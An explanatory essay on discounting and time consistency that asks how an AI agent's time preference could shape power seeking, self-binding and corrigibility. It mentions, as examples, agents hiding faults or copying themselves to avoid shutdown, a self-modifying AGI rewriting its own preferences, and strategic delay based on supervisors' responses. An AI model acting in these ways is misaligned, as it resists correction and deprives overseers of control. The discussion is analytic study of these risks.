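# How the shape of time preference affects power seeking and self-binding in agents

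## How agents discount the future and why their plans can change

Time preference is the tendency to value a reward differently depending on when it arrives, usually less the longer the wait. A person shows it by taking 90 dollars today over 100 dollars next year, and a pigeon shows it by pecking for a little grain now when waiting a few seconds would bring more. Economists, psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers describe such choices with the same mathematics. They use "agent" to mean anything that makes choices in pursuit of rewards, such as a person, an animal or a computer program.

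Some agents keep to a plan unless they learn something new, while others drop it merely because time has passed. Which kind an agent is depends on exactly how the value it places on a reward falls with delay. Economists worked out the main result in the 1950s. The difference might also affect how an agent gathers resources and power, whether it restricts and rewrites itself, and how it responds when the people in charge want to correct it or shut it down, but the size of these effects is still an open question.

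### Three discount functions

The standard model dates from an article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Samuelson assumed that an agent evaluates a plan by multiplying the satisfaction it brings in each coming period by a weight, then adding up the results. The *discount function* D(t) is the weight the agent gives now to a reward that arrives after a delay t. An immediate reward has weight 1. If D(5) is 0.6, a reward of 10 that is five periods away counts for 6 today.

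Samuelson used *exponential* weights, D(t) = δ^t with δ between 0 and 1, so each further period of delay shrinks the weight by the same factor. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, δ is usually written as γ. Earlier economists had explained patience by many factors, including the wish to leave a bequest, the uncertainty of life and the appeal of immediate pleasure. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes how Samuelson combined all of these into one number. Samuelson called the assumption "completely arbitrary", but it spread, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

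Lattimore and Hutter (2013) point out in *General Time Consistent Discounting* that an agent will discount exponentially if it runs a constant risk of dying in each period and cares about nothing after its death. The example shows why Frederick and colleagues distinguish "time discounting" from "time preference". Time discounting covers any reason to care less about a later reward, including doubt that it will come, while time preference is the narrower taste for satisfaction now over satisfaction later.

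*Hyperbolic* discounting uses the weights D(t) = 1/(1+kt), where a larger k makes the curve steeper. The weights fall quickly at short delays and slowly at long ones. Psychologists arrived at this formula largely through experiments in which animals chose between sooner and later rewards.

*Quasi-hyperbolic* discounting gives the present a weight of 1 and every later period a weight of βδ^t, with β below 1. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to conflicts within a single consumer. The factor β reduces the weight of every later period by the same proportion. Economists call the extra weight this gives the present, compared with steady discounting, *present bias*. They usually mean this formula when they say "hyperbolic discounting", even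 though it is not a hyperbola, as Rasmusen (2008) complains in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*.

Rasmusen picks values for the three formulas that bring the curves close together at a delay of six years:

| Delay in years | Exponential: 0.92^t | Hyperbolic: 1/(1+0.1t) | Quasi-hyperbolic: 0.8 × 0.96^t after year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
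| 3 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The exponential agent puts the most weight on the future at three years but by far the least at thirty. Rasmusen concludes that it makes no sense to ask which kind of discounting is more patient. A hyperbolic agent can care about the distant future three times as much as an exponential one, which is easy to miss because "hyperbolic" has come to suggest impulsiveness.

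The curves differ in the ratio between the weights on consecutive years. For the exponential agent, each additional year of waiting reduces a reward's value by 8 per cent. For the quasi-hyperbolic agent, the first year reduces it by 23 per cent and each later year by 4 per cent. For the hyperbolic agent, it falls by 9 per cent over the first year but only about 2 per cent between year 30 and year 31.

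### A choice that reverses

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give a small example of the effect of a changing ratio. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) An agent discounts by D(t) = 1/(1+t), with t in days. On Monday it knows that on Tuesday it will have to choose between receiving 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday.

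| | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Judged on Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 |
| Judged on Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 |

On Monday the agent wants its Tuesday self to wait, but on Tuesday it takes the 16, even though it has learned nothing new and the amounts and dates have not changed. This is a *preference reversal*. The agent lacks *time consistency*, which means never changing a plan merely because time has passed.

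The agent reverses its choice because Wednesday's weight relative to Tuesday's falls from two thirds when judged on Monday to one half when judged on Tuesday. The smaller reward is 53 per cent of the larger, so the agent plans on Monday to wait but takes the smaller reward on Tuesday. If the sooner reward had been 14, the agent would have chosen to wait on both days, and if it had been 21, the agent would have planned from the start to take it. A hyperbolic agent therefore reverses only those choices in which the ratio of the smaller reward to the larger lies between the two relative weights.

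An exponential agent gives Wednesday's reward δ times the weight of Tuesday's on both Monday and Tuesday, so its preference between them doesn't change. For a quasi-hyperbolic agent, the ratio is δ on Monday but drops to βδ on Tuesday, because Tuesday is then the present, so its preference can change.

### When plans hold

The economist Robert Strotz showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956) that a consumer who can revise a plan at any moment will always keep to it only if they discount exponentially. He imagined a consumer spreading a fixed stock of goods over time. Under the best plan, one more unit of consumption would add the same value at any date, after weighting for delay. When the consumer reconsiders four days later, with what remains of the stock, a date that was ten days away is six days away and is weighted accordingly. The original plan is still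 best only if the weights fall at the same proportional rate around six days as around ten. Since the consumer may reconsider at any moment, the rate must be the same at every delay, which is the defining property of exponential discounting.

This argument assumes that the weight an agent gives a future pleasure depends on its distance from now. Strotz made this assumption explicit, but many later writers left it out. He illustrated the alternative with a glass of champagne on 26 September. The drinker may weight that pleasure by how many weeks away it is, using *sliding weights*, which change as the day approaches. If the weight instead comes from 26 September being the drinker's birthday, it is a *fixed-date weight*, which belongs to the calendar date and does not change as the day approaches.

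Lattimore and Hutter, two computer scientists, dropped Strotz's assumption and let the agent have any weights whatever at each moment of its life. Write w_k(t) for the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at date t. Their theorem is that plans are stable in every possible environment exactly when the weights at each time are a rescaling of the first ones. For each k there must be some positive number α_k such that

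w_k(t) = α_k × w_1(t) for every date t from k onwards.

One direction of the proof is easy. If the agent multiplies all its weights by the same positive number, the value of every plan changes by the same factor, so the best plan stays the best.

For the other direction, suppose that the weights at time k are not a rescaling of the first ones. Then for some date t1 and later date t2, the ratio w_k(t2)/w_k(t1) differs from w_1(t2)/w_1(t1). Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of r at t1 and a reward of 1 at t2, with r halfway between the two ratios. The agent prefers the sooner reward when its ratio is below r and the later reward when its ratio is above r, so its preferences at times 1 and k conflict and the plan fails. (A conflict is even easier to find if one set of weights ignores a date that the other counts.) Miller and Yampolskiy's example fits this construction. Its ratios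 are 2/3 and 1/2, so using the midpoint would make the choice one between 17.5 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday.

Strotz's result follows from the theorem. With sliding weights, a reward t days from today has weight D(t) today and D(t−1) tomorrow. The theorem requires D(t−1) = α × D(t) with the same α for every t, so each weight is 1/α times the one before it, which is exponential discounting with δ = 1/α.

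With fixed-date weights, the agent uses its original weights at every time, so α is 1 and the plan holds whatever shape the weights have. Rasmusen illustrates the difference with the hyperbola 1/(1+0.1t). If t is a delay, the agent's preferences reverse. If t counts years from 2008, the agent's discount rates are 10 per cent for the first year and 9 per cent for the next, and continue to fall, but it never changes its mind. The two agents have identical weights in 2008, so no one could tell them apart by asking about their preferences in that year.

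Fixed-date weights can make an agent more farsighted as it ages. Suppose a reward at step t of the agent's life has weight 1/t². At step 1, the agent values the next step's reward at 25 per cent of the present one, and by step 10 this has risen to 83 per cent. The agent still keeps every plan it makes. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) calls this family of weights an effective choice for artificial agents because it keeps plans consistent and lengthens the agent's horizon. Theorists of general-purpose agents still use fixed-date weights. The main results of *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for example, extend from exponential discounting to any such weights that shrink fast enough.

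Discounting exponentially does not guarantee stable plans. Frederick and colleagues mention a person who discounts exponentially on every date but at a rate that changes from one date to the next. If the agent in the example has δ = 0.9 on Monday and δ = 0.5 on Tuesday, it plans on Monday to wait for the 30, since 30 × 0.81 = 24.3 and 16 × 0.9 = 14.4. On Tuesday it takes the 16 instead, because the 30 is then worth only 30 × 0.5 = 15.

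Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties. *Stationarity* means that delaying two payments equally never changes which one the agent prefers on a given day. *Time invariance* means that the preference stays the same if the payments and the day of choice all move later by the same amount, so discount weights depend on the delay until a payment rather than its calendar date. *Time consistency* means that the preference stays the same if only the day of choice moves. Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, if the payments and the day of choice all move later together, time invariance keeps the preference the same. If the payments then return to their original dates, stationarity keeps it the same again. Only the day of choice has moved overall, so the agent is time consistent. Millner and Heal (2018) find the same relation for infinite consumption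 streams. An experimenter who asks all the questions on one day is therefore testing stationarity, and can infer that the subject would abandon earlier plans only by assuming time invariance.

An agent with inconsistent preferences may lose none of the reward available to it, or all of it. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that values the present step and the next one fully and ignores all later steps. At each step it may stop and collect a reward, which rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. Because the next reward is always larger than the current one, the agent always plans to stop at the next step, so it never stops and never collects anything. An agent that discounts exponentially with δ = 0.9 would stop at the third offer and take 3/4.

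Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have weights like the first agent's. Lattimore and Hutter note that these programs rarely go wrong so badly, presumably because few games present them with this kind of choice. They also prove that an agent whose weights change very little loses very little. Judged by the agent's first weights, the loss is at most the sum of the changes in its weights from one step to the next, up to the point where the remaining rewards are negligible.

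### What the agent knows about itself

What the Monday agent does about Tuesday depends on whether it foresees the reversal and can act on that knowledge. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, define two extremes, which they take from Strotz and Pollak. A *naive agent* wrongly expects its later selves to share its present preferences and follow its present plan. A *sophisticated agent* correctly predicts how its later selves will choose, and plans around them. O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated.

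Add one offer to the example. On Monday somebody will pay the agent 9 on the spot to give up Tuesday's choice altogether.

| Agent | What it expects of Tuesday | Response on Monday | Result, valued on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | It will wait for the 30 | Refuses the 9 | 16 on Tuesday, worth 8 |
| Sophisticated, with no means of binding itself | It will take the 16 | Accepts the 9 | 9 |
| Sophisticated, and able to bind itself | It would take the 16 if it could | Removes the 16 from Tuesday's options | 30 on Wednesday, worth 10 |

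The last agent practises *self-binding*, which is any step an agent takes to restrict or change its own later choices, such as removing an option or rewriting its preferences. On Monday, the agent values the ability to bind itself at 1 more than the buyer's offer, so it would pay up to that much for it, while an agent with stable plans would pay nothing.

Strotz described the same three cases. The "spendthrift" does not notice the inconsistency. An agent following the "strategy of consistent planning" chooses the best plan that its later selves will actually carry out. The third case is the "strategy of precommitment", and Strotz gave a personal example of it, which was taking a nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments and forgoing the interest.

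Foresight does not always help an agent that cannot bind itself. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when the pleasure is immediate and the downside comes later, a sophisticated person may give in sooner than a naive one. A person who knows they will give in tomorrow has less to gain by holding out today.

Even when agents can bind themselves, doing so has drawbacks. Strotz thought that people commit themselves less often than the theory would suggest because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and so will make sacrifices to keep their options open. The same agent can therefore have one reason to close off options and another to accumulate them.

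### Power, correction and four views

That tension affects the pursuit of *power*, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals through resources, open options or continued operation. Money and computing hardware are forms of power because they help with almost any aim. Formal definitions therefore average an agent's success over many possible goals. Gathering power generally means giving something up now for a later benefit, so its appeal depends on how the agent discounts the future.

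*Corrigibility* is an agent's disposition not to interfere when its designers correct it or shut it down. A program is not corrigible if it hides a fault from its engineers or copies itself to another machine before a shutdown. Shutdown deprives an agent of future rewards, so its incentive to avoid shutdown depends on how much weight it gives those rewards.

There are four main views of how the shape of time preference affects power seeking and self-binding. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent able to rewrite its own preferences would have a motive to fix the weight it now gives each calendar date, which would end its inconsistency over time, though they list several reasons it might hold off. In a second view, which descends from Strotz and Laibson, the agent is a succession of selves playing a game against one another, and their conflict lasts as long as none of them can fully bind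 the rest. A third view is that patience matters more than shape, because an agent that gives the distant future a lot of weight has reason to seek power whether its discount curve is exponential or hyperbolic. The fourth is that hyperbolic choices do not show a preference for the present, because doubt about whether a later reward will arrive, or a rule of thumb that works well for foraging animals, can lead to the same choices.

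## The view that self-modifying agents fix their time preferences

An agent that foresees making a choice it now dislikes can remove the option in advance or change what it will want. People have little control over their preferences, but a computer program might be able to edit the code that sets its discount weights. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an AGI with inconsistent time preferences would have good reason to do so.

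### The motive for a rewrite

Miller and Yampolskiy start from the work of Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI systems to protect their goals from change. An agent whose goals change will usually do less to achieve its current ones, so by its current standards the change is a loss. Omohundro allowed for exceptions involving other agents. For example, an agent that can be blackmailed may gain by making itself dislike paying, provided that blackmailers can see the change. Miller and Yampolskiy apply this exception to the agent's own future. On Tuesday the agent will act on different weights than on Monday, so from Monday's standpoint its Tuesday self is in some sense another agent, and rewriting that self's preferences would improve how it behaves.

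Miller and Yampolskiy think the definition of a preference prevents the agent on Monday from simply accepting what it will want on Tuesday. An agent's weights describe the trade-offs it wants between dates. If it were content on Monday with the trade-off it will make on Tuesday, its Monday weights would already contain that trade-off.

Trading gives an agent a second motive to fix its time preferences. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, with weights 1/(1+t), is due to receive 16 on Tuesday. On Monday a dealer offers to exchange this for 30 on Wednesday, for a fee of 1. The agent accepts, because it values 30 on Wednesday at 10 and 16 on Tuesday at only 8. On Tuesday the dealer offers to reverse the exchange for a fee of 0.5. The agent accepts again, because it now values the 30 at 15, which is less than 16 today. It ends up with the 16 it started with, having paid 1.5 in fees. Philosophers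 call such a sequence a money pump, and economists call it a Dutch book. According to *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski 2024), many writers have concluded from it that every form of discounting except the exponential is irrational.

One edit on Monday solves both problems. The agent rewrites its code so that Tuesday's reward keeps its Monday weight of 1/2 and Wednesday's reward keeps its Monday weight of 1/3. On Tuesday, the reward of 16 then counts for 8 and the reward of 30 counts for 10, so the agent waits for the 30 and won't pay to swap back.

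Miller and Yampolskiy list several reasons why an agent might delay or refuse to edit its time preferences, including limits its creators place on its code. They also think an AGI whose preferences emerged unplanned would almost certainly start out time-inconsistent, since most ways of discounting are inconsistent. That holds only if the weight the AGI gives to an outcome depends on how far away it is from the present, rather than on its calendar date. They do not examine which kind of discounting tends to emerge.

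### The curve after the rewrite

A self-modifying agent would not, in general, turn itself into an exponential discounter. It would use its present weights to choose its new ones, and the new weights that best serve its present preferences are the same weights, fixed to calendar dates. It is easy to assume otherwise because exponential discounting is the only consistent kind when weights depend on the delay from the present.

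Suppose that the agent rewrites itself in year 0, when a reward t years away has weight 1/(1+t). After m years, a reward that is t years ahead lies t + m years from the rewrite. Its weight is therefore

1/(1 + t + m),

which is the formula Miller and Yampolskiy give. An immediate reward in year m has weight 1/(1+m). Dividing the first weight by the second gives the value of waiting t years relative to having the reward at once:

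(1 + m)/(1 + m + t) = 1/(1 + t/(1+m)).

This is still a hyperbola, with k equal to 1/(1+m) instead of 1. Its shape never changes, but it becomes flatter every year.

| Years since the rewrite | k | Value kept over one more year's wait | Wait that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 year |
| 9 | 1/10 | 10/11 | 10 years |
| 99 | 1/100 | 100/101 | 100 years |

An agent that never rewrote itself would stay on the first row, and in every year of its life it would value a reward one year away half as much as an immediate one. *A hypothesis concerning discounting* (abramdemski, 2012), a short LessWrong post, had already predicted the same result for an agent that could modify itself perfectly. The agent would fix its hyperbola to one point in time, and its discounting would then flatten out over the rest of its life.

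If the year-0 agent gave itself an exponential discount curve, it would be too patient early on and too impatient later, judged by its year-0 weights. Suppose it chose δ = 0.9. Offered 20 in year 1 or 25 in year 2, it would wait, though by its year-0 weights the 20 is worth 10 and the 25 only 8.3. Offered 93 in year 20 or 100 in year 21, it would take the 93, though by those weights the 100 is worth slightly more. A different δ would only change when the agent switches from too patient to too impatient.

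The assumption that self-modification leads to exponential discounting is nearly true for a quasi-hyperbolic agent. The weights it would fix are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Each weight after βδ is δ times the one before, so the rewritten agent discounts exponentially from the second period onwards. Economists mostly work with the quasi-hyperbolic formula, which may be one source of the assumption.

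The date on which a hyperbolic agent rewrites itself has a lasting effect on its preferences. Suppose two identical agents gain the ability to edit themselves, one in year 0 and the other in year 9. In year 9, the first agent values a reward one year away at 10/11 of an immediate one, while the second has just fixed a discount curve that values it at 1/2. Both agents will follow their plans from then on, but those plans will often differ.

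Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, objects that how long an agent has already lived should not affect how much it cares about its future. Podgorski replies that a pattern of preferences can be permissible without any reason that favours it over others, and that age need not be what explains why patience changes with age. Podgorski illustrates the second point with an example from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. A person cares about later selves according to how closely they are connected psychologically, and knows that the connection is closer between Monday and Tuesday than between Friday and Saturday. That person will discount the next day less on Monday than on Friday, even though the date itself does not matter to them. A rewritten agent's patience changes with age for a different reason, because the agent is still carrying out the preferences it had when it made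 the edit. Ahmed could ask why those old preferences should bind it now, but the agent no longer has any others, so the question gives it no motive to change.

### A horizon that grows with age

Computer scientists arrived at the same kind of agent for a different reason. They wanted a learning program that would plan further ahead as it gained experience, without anyone having to set a planning limit in advance. Lattimore and Hutter recommend weights of t^(−β) on fixed dates, with β above 1. They note that at step t of its life, an agent with these weights will consider a number of future steps roughly proportional to t.

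Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives an example in which an agent's horizon grows in exact proportion to its age. Let the reward at step k have weight 1/(k(k+1)), which is close to 1/k². Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the terms cancel and the weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k. Hutter defines the *effective horizon* as the number of steps after which only half of the remaining weight is left. The remaining weight falls to half of 1/k at step 2k, so the horizon at step k is exactly k steps. An exponential agent with γ = 0.95, by contrast, has a horizon of about 14 steps at every age. Hutter adds that people aged k years do not usually seem to plan for more than about the next k years.

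The choice of one half is arbitrary, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the horizon for any fraction of the remaining weight. If the horizon must cover 90 per cent of that weight, the agent with weights 1/t² looks ahead about nine times its age, while the exponential agent always looks 45 steps ahead.

The weights of a plain hyperbola, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, have an infinite sum, so an agent that uses them has infinite weight beyond every date and no effective horizon in Hutter's sense. It would value a permanent income of one penny a year above any single payment, however large, and it could not rank two permanent incomes by their totals because both are infinite. Lattimore and Hutter avoid this by raising the hyperbola to a power β slightly above 1, or by considering only environments in which rewards eventually dwindle. The first repair gives the rewritten agent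 weights of 1/(1+t+m)^β, which is the power-law curve they recommend. Its horizon grows with age.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated such an agent. At each step it could collect 4 immediately or continue along a path that paid nothing for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. With weights of t^(−1.01) on fixed dates, it took the 4 for about 100 steps, then alternated between the two options, and by the end of the 200 steps was always following the path. The researchers detected no changes of plan. At one setting, a hyperbolic agent with sliding weights planned at every step to take the 4 once more and then start along the path, but it never did. It collected 792 in total, compared with 33,000 for an agent that followed the path throughout.

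These runs show the two patterns, but their timing is suspect. Under the stated formula, the first 1,000 would have been worth about 164 to the power-law agent at the outset, while six payments of 4 would have been worth less than 10, so the agent should have followed the path from the first step. The hyperbolic agent's timing doesn't match its formula either. Either the program's approximate search or the way it applied the weights must have differed from the printed formulas.

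### Trades that an agent foresees

The money pump worked because the agent did not foresee the second trade. If it knew on Monday that it would pay to swap back on Tuesday, the first fee would buy it nothing, so it would refuse the first trade and the dealer would earn nothing.

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives a fuller example. An agent lives for three days and starts with 3, 2 and 1 units to consume on those days. Its satisfaction each day is the logarithm of what it consumes. It discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so each day's self cares half as much about every later day as about its own. A dealer makes it one offer on each of the first two days. If the agent is naive, it first trades its holding for 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units. On the second day, it trades the remaining units for 1.84 and 0.92 over the last two days. It ends up with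 less for every day than it started with. If the agent is sophisticated, the dealer cannot find a profitable offer, so the agent keeps its original units.

Even naive agents are safe when dealers compete. In the same example, rival dealers bid the profit away, and the naive agent trades from 3, 2, 1 to 3, 1.5, 1.5 and back to 3, 2, 1. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a general version in *Safety in Markets*. If a consumer's satisfaction can be added up date by date, then in a competitive market they never make a series of trades that strictly reduces what they began with, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. In an earlier version with the same title, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add that when trading has costs, money pumps are plausible only against agents with wrong beliefs about their future behaviour.

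Foresight does not protect agents from every money pump. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes one that works on agents who foresee it, but those agents have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent with changing time preferences need not have circular preferences on a given day.

The agent may still have to pay for protection. Suppose it already holds the claim to 30 on Wednesday and knows that on Tuesday a dealer will offer it 15.5 on the spot for that claim. It will accept, because on Tuesday the claim is worth 15 to it. On Monday the claim is worth 10 to it and the 15.5 it expects from the sale is worth only 7.75, so it would pay up to 2.25 for a binding promise that the dealer will stay away. If it pays 2, it keeps the claim it already had and is 2 poorer. Laibson's dealer has no such promise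 to sell, and in a market with many dealers the promise would be worthless because another dealer would make the offer. But if there is only one dealer and it can make binding promises, an agent can lose money because it foresees the sale.

A more general loss remains even when nobody exploits the agent. Laibson changes the starting amounts to 2.5, 2 and 1.5, and lets a sophisticated agent trade consumption between days one for one in a competitive market. The agent ends up consuming 3, 2 and 1 on the three days. The table gives the value of each outcome to each of the agent's three selves. The last row adds an agent that fixes its weights on the first day.

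| Outcome | Consumption on days 1, 2 and 3 | First self | Second self | Third self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 1.47 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Free trade with foresight | 3, 2, 1 | 1.45 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Free trade after a rewrite | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

Free trade leaves all three selves worse off than no trade. The first self trades anyway because it knows that if it left its own 2.5 alone, the second self would rearrange the remaining 3.5 into about 2.3 and 1.2, an outcome the first self values at only 1.42. Its best reply is to consume more on the first day.

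By fixing its weights, the first self gets the outcome it likes best. Laibson notes that the agent could also get this outcome by buying a contract, if it foresaw the problem and nobody could undo the contract later. So the money-loss argument applies to naive agents facing a dealer with market power, but hardly applies to agents with foresight. For agents with foresight, the better argument for a rewrite is that the first self loses the difference between 1.45 and 1.50 because it can't rely on the second.

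In the second self's column, the rewrite scores 0.61, less than either alternative, measured by the weights that self would have had without the rewrite. The first self therefore gains partly by making the second self worse off by those weights. The second self won't object, because after the rewrite it no longer has them.

### Accepting the later self's preferences

abramdemski's post also describes a second way to end the inconsistency. Instead of forcing later selves to conform to its preferences, the present self can adopt theirs. Knowing that it will discount steeply next year, it accepts the steep rate for next year's choices now. abramdemski connects this with the advice to live in the present, and in the extreme case with the mystic's belief that only the present moment matters.

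One way to make the idea exact is to define the agent's well-being today as today's satisfaction plus δ times tomorrow's overall well-being. Tomorrow's well-being includes that of the day after, discounted as tomorrow's self would discount it, so the weights on satisfaction are 1, δ, δ², δ³ and so on. This version gives exponential discounting for any δ between 0 and 1. abramdemski therefore suspects that almost any discount factor could be stable, and that influences other than the drive for consistency determine which one an agent reaches.

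An agent with full control of its code would have little reason to take the second route. If the hyperbolic agent with k = 1 accepted a factor of 1/2 for each year's wait, a reward ten years away would fall from 1/11 of its full value to 1/1,024. By the agent's present weights, that is much worse than fixing its curve. abramdemski proposes the second route mainly for people, who find it hard to impose their plans on their later selves. The post offers both routes as a guess about why people seem to grow out of hyperbolic discounting. In the comments, abramdemski conceded that this guess might be wrong, since some evidence suggested that people discount consistently anyway.

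Caring about later selves does not always make an agent consistent, either. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a decision maker who looks ahead in a logically consistent way must take account of its later selves' overall well-being. If the agent directly counts the well-being of every later self, and not only tomorrow's, it counts distant satisfactions several times over. For example, if tomorrow's well-being has a weight of 0.4, the next day's 0.4², the next 0.4³ and so on, then the weights on satisfaction are 1, 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on, each 0.8 times the last after the first drop. These are quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 1/2 and δ = 0.8, so an agent that cares about all its later selves in this way will still reverse its choices.

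## The view that an agent stays in conflict with its later selves

The argument for fixing one's time preferences assumes an agent that can edit them, wants to, and does. Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AGI might not edit them, at least at first. An agent that leaves its preferences alone must deal in some other way with later selves that will want different things. Economists model such an agent as a series of players in a game, one for each moment of choice.

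### Reasons not to rewrite

The simplest reason is that an AGI may be unable to change its preferences. Its creators may have locked them, perhaps because they believed they had got them right. This is the strongest of the six reasons, because it does not depend on what the agent wants and could hold for as long as the preferences stay locked.

An agent might also be able to edit its preferences but not want to. Miller and Yampolskiy compare it to a person who wants to marry someone very charitable but knows that charitable people often put strangers ahead of their families. Even if the person could edit away their annoyance at this, they might feel that doing so would change too much of who they are. The comparison is not close, because the person has two conflicting wishes at the same time, while the Monday agent has one wish and expects its Tuesday self to have another. Miller and Yampolskiy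 themselves argue that an agent cannot be content with preferences it does not yet have. The remaining explanation is that the agent dislikes editing more than it values the benefit of the edit. An agent could have such a dislike, but hyperbolic discounting gives no reason to expect it.

An agent that can easily bind its later self does not need to rewrite it. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest some drastic ways to bind it, such as leaving the later self with less intelligence, fewer resources or corrupted information. If the later self knows what its predecessor wanted and that its predecessor could think more clearly, it may follow the old plan to avoid a bad mistake. The method fails if the later self could face too many situations for its predecessor to give instructions for each, and a less intelligent self may also decide badly. The agent also has to give up power to keep control of its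 later self.

Rewriting also takes time. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI racing to claim resources in an expanding universe, where every nanosecond of delay puts some of them permanently out of reach. Such an agent might put off the edit. The race explains only a short wait, but present bias can make the wait endless. Suppose that making the edit lowers the agent's utility by 10 that day, that each day without it loses 3 through bad decisions, and that the agent gives all later losses half weight (β = 1/2, δ = 1). Editing today loses 10, while editing tomorrow loses 3 + 10/2 = 8, so a naive agent waits until tomorrow, when it makes the same calculation again. The inconsistency that the edit would remove therefore keeps the agent from ever making it.

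An agent might also delay for strategic reasons, because of how the people supervising it would respond.

The sixth reason comes from physics. A rewritten agent needs to know how much time has passed since the edit, but under relativity a clock runs slower than others if it moves very fast or is near a massive object. Miller and Yampolskiy think an agent that expects to travel under such conditions might have no absolute measure of elapsed time. However, the agent only needs to choose one clock, such as its own, and keep using it. Its preferences among whole courses of events then never change, so it keeps to its plans. Copies of the agent can still disagree, as in Miller and Yampolskiy's example, where a clone returns from a fast journey having experienced less time than the original and the two want different trade-offs.

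An agent could stay in conflict with its later selves permanently if its code is locked, if it strongly dislikes editing that code, or if it postpones the edit forever. The other reasons mostly delay the edit or lead the agent to bind itself in another way.

### One agent as a series of players

Strotz called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to a family of brothers living off an estate. The oldest brother decides how to divide each year's income. Everyone knows that each year the oldest will die and the next brother, who has favourites of his own, will take over. While he is in charge, the oldest can put the estate into an irrevocable trust or spend heavily on his favourites. Strotz doubted that an economist could say what such a family wants, or what a single person wants when their preferences shift.

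*On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) applied the idea to a nation in which each generation decides how much to save but cannot dictate what the next one does. In 1973 Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari treated each period of decision as a separate player and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices such that no player gains by changing only its own. Laibson combined these ideas in 1997 by using Phelps and Pollak's weights in a game between one consumer's successive selves.

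Each self in Laibson's game can bind the next only by putting savings into an account that takes one period to release the money, so the next self cannot spend it at once. Pensions and houses work roughly this way. Laibson notes that these and other assets that are hard to spend quickly made up over two thirds of American households' $28.5 trillion in domestic assets in 1994, though people also own them for other reasons. If income does not vary too much, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which each self spends all the cash that the previous self left available.

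This binding is only partial, because today's self cannot stop tomorrow's self from spending tomorrow's wages. In one of Laibson's examples, income alternates between good and bad years, and the consumer has savings worth about three times a good year's income. A 1 per cent change in income still goes with a 0.4 per cent change in spending, although the consumer foresees every change and would prefer to spend more evenly.

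A contract that forced tomorrow's self to save would solve this problem, but Laibson excludes such contracts for two reasons. First, tomorrow's self could renegotiate the contract with the other party. If the game has a last period, this will happen in the period before it, so it will also happen in the one before that, and so on back to the first. Second, American courts are unwilling to enforce a penalty that exceeds the other party's loss, and the other party loses nothing when a saver fails to save. Easy credit weakens even the partial binding, because people can borrow at once against savings that they cannot yet withdraw. Laibson concludes that financial innovation can leave consumers worse off by making their wealth too easy to spend.

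### Choosing with later selves in mind

When a self cannot bind later selves, it can still predict what they will do and choose its own action accordingly. If every self does this, the result is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a rule that sets each self's action in every possible situation so that no self could do better by changing only its own action. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) describes this from the point of view of one self, whose action must be the best available given that all later selves will follow the same rule. The condition also covers situations that the agent never expects to reach, so no self can rely on a threat or promise that a later self would not carry out.

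If the game has a last step, the agent can find the equilibrium by working backwards. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with three steps. At step 1 the agent can take a reward of 4 and receive nothing more, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, then at step 2 it can take 3 followed by nothing, or 1 followed by 3 at step 3. The first self gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2. The second self gives step 2 a weight of 3 and step 3 a weight of 1.

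| Course of action | Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Continue, then take the 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

The first self likes the last course best, valuing it at 9. But if it continues, the second self will take the 3, because the second self values that at 9 and the last course at 6. The first self would then get 5, so it stops at once and gets 8. A naive agent would continue in the hope of 9 and get 5.

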